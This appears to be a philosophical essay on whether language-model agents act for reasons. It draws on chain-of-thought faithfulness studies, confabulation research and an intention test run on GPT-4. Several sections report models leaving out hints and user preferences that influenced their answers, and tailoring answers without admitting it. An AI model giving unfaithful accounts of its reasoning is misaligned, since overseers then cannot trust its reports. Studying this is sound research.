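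A language model need not be acting in everything it writes, since prediction still explains much of what these models produce. Butlin also held that only systems that search ahead with a model of their environment act for reasons. His 2022 paper described how a language model might do this. A chatbot could predict how a user would respond to different replies, evaluate the resulting conversations, and choose its reply accordingly. If an agent writes that one command would delete the user's files and another would not, then gives the second command, it has used its text to search ahead only if what it wrote affected which command it gave.

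### Planting a hint

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before its answer. Researchers call it faithful if it reports what influenced the answer. They can test this by planting an influence and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to difficult questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert (described in Young 2026, *Lie to Me*). The features systematically shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

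In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. The chains of thought that left out these hints tended to be longer than those that acknowledged them, so lack of space does not explain the omissions. When reinforcement learning made models use hints more, they still mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

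Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public, all trained partly by reinforcement learning. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each kind of hint. All the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to that answer. Young counted the hint as an influence in these cases, and another language model judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged it.

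| What the hint claims | Chains of thought that acknowledge it |
|---|---|
| The model itself gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% |

On the judge's count, the average was 69.7 per cent and individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, so even the best model left out the hint about one time in ten. Size made little difference. These figures depend heavily on the method of counting. A second procedure, which began with a search for telltale phrases, gave an average of 82.6 per cent for the same cases, and for one model it gave 98.9 per cent where the judge had given 68.3. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost twice its score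 in the earlier study, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. A single percentage is therefore not a reliable measure of a model's faithfulness.

A model's private reasoning can also differ from its answer to the user. By a rough keyword count, GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93 per cent of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers.

An agent gets much of its information from tools, and its written reasoning appears to be less reliable when it uses that information. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. They revealed the user's leanings either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. Sometimes a summary stated the preference, and sometimes the model had to infer it from material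 such as emails. Among the answers that took the user's side, they measured how often the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer.

All 15 models admitted this less often when the information came through a tool, and less often when they had to infer it. The gap between user message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. The share of all answers that follow the preference without admitting it is:

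unadmitted share = share that follow × (1 − share of those that admit it)

If half the answers follow the preference and a fifth of these admit it, for example, the share that follow it without admitting it is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Some of these answers may match the preference by coincidence, since a model can take the user's side on a two-sided question without being influenced, and answers took the user's side between 43 and 58 per cent of the time. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem, but did not remove it, by excluding cases in which the model already took a firm position without the information.

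A model may answer for a reason that it leaves out of its written account. A professor's opinion is evidence, for example, so a model might treat it as a reason for choosing an answer and fail to say so. Young also tried moving the wrong answer to the first position on the list, but an answer's position is no evidence that it is correct. If a model drifts towards the first position, the position is at most a reason why it chose the answer. The hint experiments show that the written account is incomplete, but they cannot show whether an omitted influence was a reason for which the model answered or only a cause.

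A model may also write down a consideration that has no effect on its answer. To find out, researchers have to change the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Young reports that Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models, cutting chains of thought short and inserting mistakes, and found that the effect varied considerably from task to task. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a more direct test, which inserted a reason for leaving out someone, such as Einstein, into the model's own chain of thought. Some inserted reasons were extreme, such as a hatred of all humans, and others mild, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name. As the title indicates, the inserted reasoning affected the outputs, and the models did not say so.

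A language model's written reasoning can guide what it does, though the model's later account of its reasons may omit this influence. When the reasoning does guide behaviour, a consideration in the text plays a role like that of the Sokoban agent's plan, because changing the consideration changes the behaviour.

### Human confabulation

People also misreport their reasons, as they did when position influenced their choice among identical pairs of nylon stockings. *Stranger than Fiction* calls this confabulation, meaning answering a question without knowing the answer or intending to deceive. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) suggests that language models may do something structurally similar, producing plausible explanations disconnected from the actual causes.

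A later experiment misled people about what they had chosen. Participants picked which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, and the experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports that they pointed out the swap in only 13 per cent of these trials. In most of the others, they gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

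This does not show that people have no access to their reasons. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* itself offers evidence, partly from participants' pupils, that they registered some swaps they did not report. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* found that people described how they had made choices, such as which home to rent, more accurately than observers did. *People confabulate with high confidence* links confident confabulation to decisions with only weak internal support, which a choice between two similar faces might have.

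*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) credits Smith and Miller with another objection to the stockings experiment. The position effect appears only across the group, so it cannot show which participants were wrong about themselves. The hint experiments are better in this respect because a researcher can give the same model the same question with and without the hint, whereas a person would remember having answered it.

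The evidence that models have a comparable advantage over observers is less encouraging. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models guessed an author's age and later explained their mistakes. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical, and its explanations mentioned stereotyping in 68 of 114 sessions. Yet in separate sessions where it judged the answers blind, it had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence of the six. Its explanations may have been correct, but it could have written them from general knowledge of how people misjudge authors.

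An agent can misreport its reasons and still act for reasons. Participants in confabulation studies give unreliable reports, but we have other evidence that they act for reasons, such as the way they adjust their behavior when circumstances change. Dung's proposal to look for reflection in a model's verbal reasoning also requires evidence from behavior. A model that writes "this is a bad reason" has rejected the reason only if it then acts differently. One therefore needs tests that do not assume the model's statements are true.

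### A test of intention

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose such a test. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if, were that outcome guaranteed anyway, it would have no need to choose as it did. More exactly, the agent chose action a in order to cause an outcome if:

value of a ≤ value of some alternative to a, with the outcome guaranteed

In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the payout is worth 10 to Bob and losing the garage is worth −4. Starting the fire is then worth 6, and leaving the garage alone is worth 0. If Bob would get the payout anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 10, so he would not start the fire. This means he intends to get the payout. If the car would be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still be worth 0, so he would still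 start the fire. He therefore does not intend to destroy the car, even if he knew the fire would reach it.

Sometimes guaranteeing a single outcome would not remove an agent's need to act. Alice gives to charity because it helps people, impresses her friends and lowers her taxes. Suppose each benefit is worth 2 to her and the donation costs 3, so that donating is worth 6 − 3 = 3. If one benefit were guaranteed whether or not she donated, keeping her money would be worth only 2, so she would still donate. If two were guaranteed, keeping it would be worth 4, and she would not. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest sets of outcomes that would remove the need to act if guaranteed, and count every outcome in such a set as intended. Each of the three benefits belongs to such a set, so all three are intended. Alice also receives the charity's newsletter, but this doesn't count as intended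 because it belongs to no such set.

The values and expected outcomes in these calculations are the agent's own, so the nephew who runs over a pedestrian without recognising him as his uncle does not intend to kill him. Researchers usually cannot read off what an artificial agent expects, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which one guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent does what is best for it however its environment is changed, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. The CoinRun agent keeps running right even with a coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its running.

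They then tried the test on GPT-4, a leading language model at the time. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the test's standard, it had intended to get him medical help. In another trial, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit and stopped once the user mentioned a banana, but kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple instead. When the researchers told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey".

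In one case the test gave the wrong result. GPT-4 translated a French text on how to make an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the text's subject until the user named the explosive, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The added sentence both guaranteed the outcome, that the user would know how to make the explosive, and named the explosive, so an experimenter should also test the name without the claim that he already knows.

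These demonstrations do not measure how often GPT-4 passes, and a small change of wording can alter what a model writes. The test also covers only reasons that concern outcomes. Someone may return an umbrella because she borrowed it, and no future outcome fully captures that reason. The test is still useful because it does not depend on what the agent says about itself, and it separates what the agent aimed for from what it merely brought about.

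### Objections that memory and tools weaken

Several philosophers and scientists deny that language models can be agents at all. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. This requires states that mean something to the agent itself, and the ability to take its actions as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
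4. Language models of the usual design have neither the states nor the ability.
5. So they are not morally responsible.

An agent could act for a reason without being responsible, as small children do. But Keshet also says that reasons do not guide the models' outputs, and much of the support for the fourth step is relevant to that claim.

Part of the support comes from how models choose words. The network gives each possible next word a probability, and a program usually picks one partly by chance. Keshet rightly says that chance does not make an output the model's own. But chance is not necessary, because the 12 models still reasoned and answered when Young set them to always take the most probable word. If these models are not guided by reasons, it must be because of how they compute the probabilities.

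Keshet says that models arrive at the reasons they state by learning statistical regularities in text, and that training never uses the model's own sampled words. This is true of a model trained only to predict text and given a single prompt, but not of models trained by reinforcement, which produce their own attempts and change according to how these turn out. Keshet adds that even a model that reasons in steps is only producing likely words. But Hooker and Kim point out that explaining the mechanism does not rule out an explanation in terms of reasons. If it did, an account of nerve cells would rule out human reasons too.

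A further argument is that a model trained on text connects words only to other words. The Othello network shows that a model can form a representation of a board from a list of moves and use it, but the moves determine the state of the board, whereas no text determines whether a particular kitchen floor is wet now. An agent with tools is in a better position because, if it writes that a file contains an error, running the program can prove it wrong. Keshet replies that models that also take in images or sound still rely on text and often describe things that are not there. This shows that these models have poor contact with the world, but not that they have none.

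In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the enactivist account of autonomy, on which an agent sustains itself and sets its own norms. They reject the view that language models are mere parrots, and call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton", or a library that talks. One of their objections is that a language model is neither produced by its own activity nor even affected by it. Another, which they think applies only partially, is that the model is not the lasting source of its interaction with its surroundings.

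Both objections fit a chatbot that waits for a question and keeps nothing afterwards. An agent that writes notes and reads them the next day is affected by its own activity, though it still does not build or repair itself. An agent that works for hours, with each result prompting its next command, also keeps the interaction going once someone has started it.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil designed their threshold not to require life or consciousness. In their model, what an agent does depends on its own accessible history, the actions available to it and its environment, and its actions change all three. A bare language model has no history of its own, since every copy starts each conversation in the same state.

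Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil find a better candidate in the characters that Park and colleagues created in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each character starts with a paragraph about its job, relationships and personality. John Lin, for example, is a pharmacist who loves to help people. Each character then stores what it observes, and a language model uses these memories to plan what the character does. They accept that these characters fit their model within the simulation. But the characters sometimes retrieved the wrong memory or made up events, and the more often that happens, the less their history explains what they do.

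### Objections that survive

Memory and tools do not give an agent norms of its own, the third condition that Barandiaran and Almendros set. A language model agent can lose its notes or fail at its task without having anything at stake in the enactivist sense. How much this matters depends on whether acting for reasons requires such a stake.

A related requirement is that agents develop new goals. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil give the example of a capuchin monkey that learns to crack food open with a stone and then starts cracking open anything it finds. They think designers still prepare language model agents for particular tasks and prescribe what the agents should learn. GPT-4 did adopt the goal of getting the user to say "monkey", but only as a step towards "banana". However, the lack of new goals counts more against an agent's independence than against its having reasons, since a cook who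 makes only what customers order still salts the soup for a reason.

Keshet's point about commitment is harder to answer. A model may say in one conversation that people should keep their promises, defend breaking them in another, and be unable to reconcile the two. An agent with memory could record a promise and later refuse an instruction because of it. But the record would express a commitment only if the agent kept to it under pressure, and the experiments by Gema and colleagues suggest that a user's emails may be enough to change which side a model takes. Such an agent might act for a reason on one occasion without having a settled view of what counts as a reason.

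Functionalists define mental states by what they do, whatever they are made of. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out that agents like those in Smallville form plans from stored beliefs and desires, an architecture "familiar from folk psychology". On the functionalist view, whether a stored entry is a belief depends on how the agent uses and revises it, not on its label. Suppose an agent has recorded that its user is allergic to nuts. This one entry functions much like a belief if it changes which groceries the agent orders, which recipes it suggests and what it tells a restaurant, and if the agent corrects it when a doctor's letter contradicts it.

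Keshet answers that producing the same outputs from the same inputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. This is true of the giant look-up table, but most functionalists also care about what happens inside the system. Keshet compares a model to a thermometer, which can malfunction but cannot be mistaken about the temperature. The agent with the allergy note is different, because it can find out that the note is wrong and act on the correction. If Keshet still insists that the note means nothing to the agent, it is unclear what observation could support or refute that claim.

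### Playing a character

On the role-play view, a language model only plays a character who has reasons. An actor playing Othello pretends to smother Desdemona for reasons to do with the play, and only his character is jealous. Similarly, GPT-4 may write what a helpful assistant would say about a heart attack without wanting to help anyone. Park and colleagues take a similar view of their own creations, comparing them to animated Disney characters that seem believable but have no genuine agency.

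The view fits a bare model well. Depending on the opening it is given, the model will continue the speech of a doctor or a poisoner, and nothing in its training favours either one's aims. The view also explains why a pure text predictor might pass Ward and colleagues' test. In ordinary writing, someone hinting at a word stops when the other person says it, so a good predictor would stop there too. The test would then detect the character's intention.

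The comparison with an actor is weaker for an agent that acts through tools, because when the character deletes a file, the file is really gone. An actor also has reasons of his own, such as earning a living, which explain why he plays the part and when he stops. If the model has no such reasons, the considerations that guide the character are the only candidates for the reasons for which the whole system acts. If the model does have other aims, which it pursues by playing the helpful assistant, it has reasons, but they are not the ones it states.

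A defender of the view can reply that the lack of an author would not give a novel's characters real reasons. On this reply, it matters whether anything in the system keeps the character's aims stable. In a bare model, only the prompt does, and a few new sentences can replace those aims. Reinforcement training could make some aims more stable, because it changes the weights that produce every character and rewards whatever gets tasks done. An experimenter could test this by giving an agent different names, personalities and manners of speaking, and observing whether it still checks the tests before declaring a program repaired. If it did so as every character, and stopped when the tests no longer showed whether the program worked, the aim would not belong only to the character it was playing.
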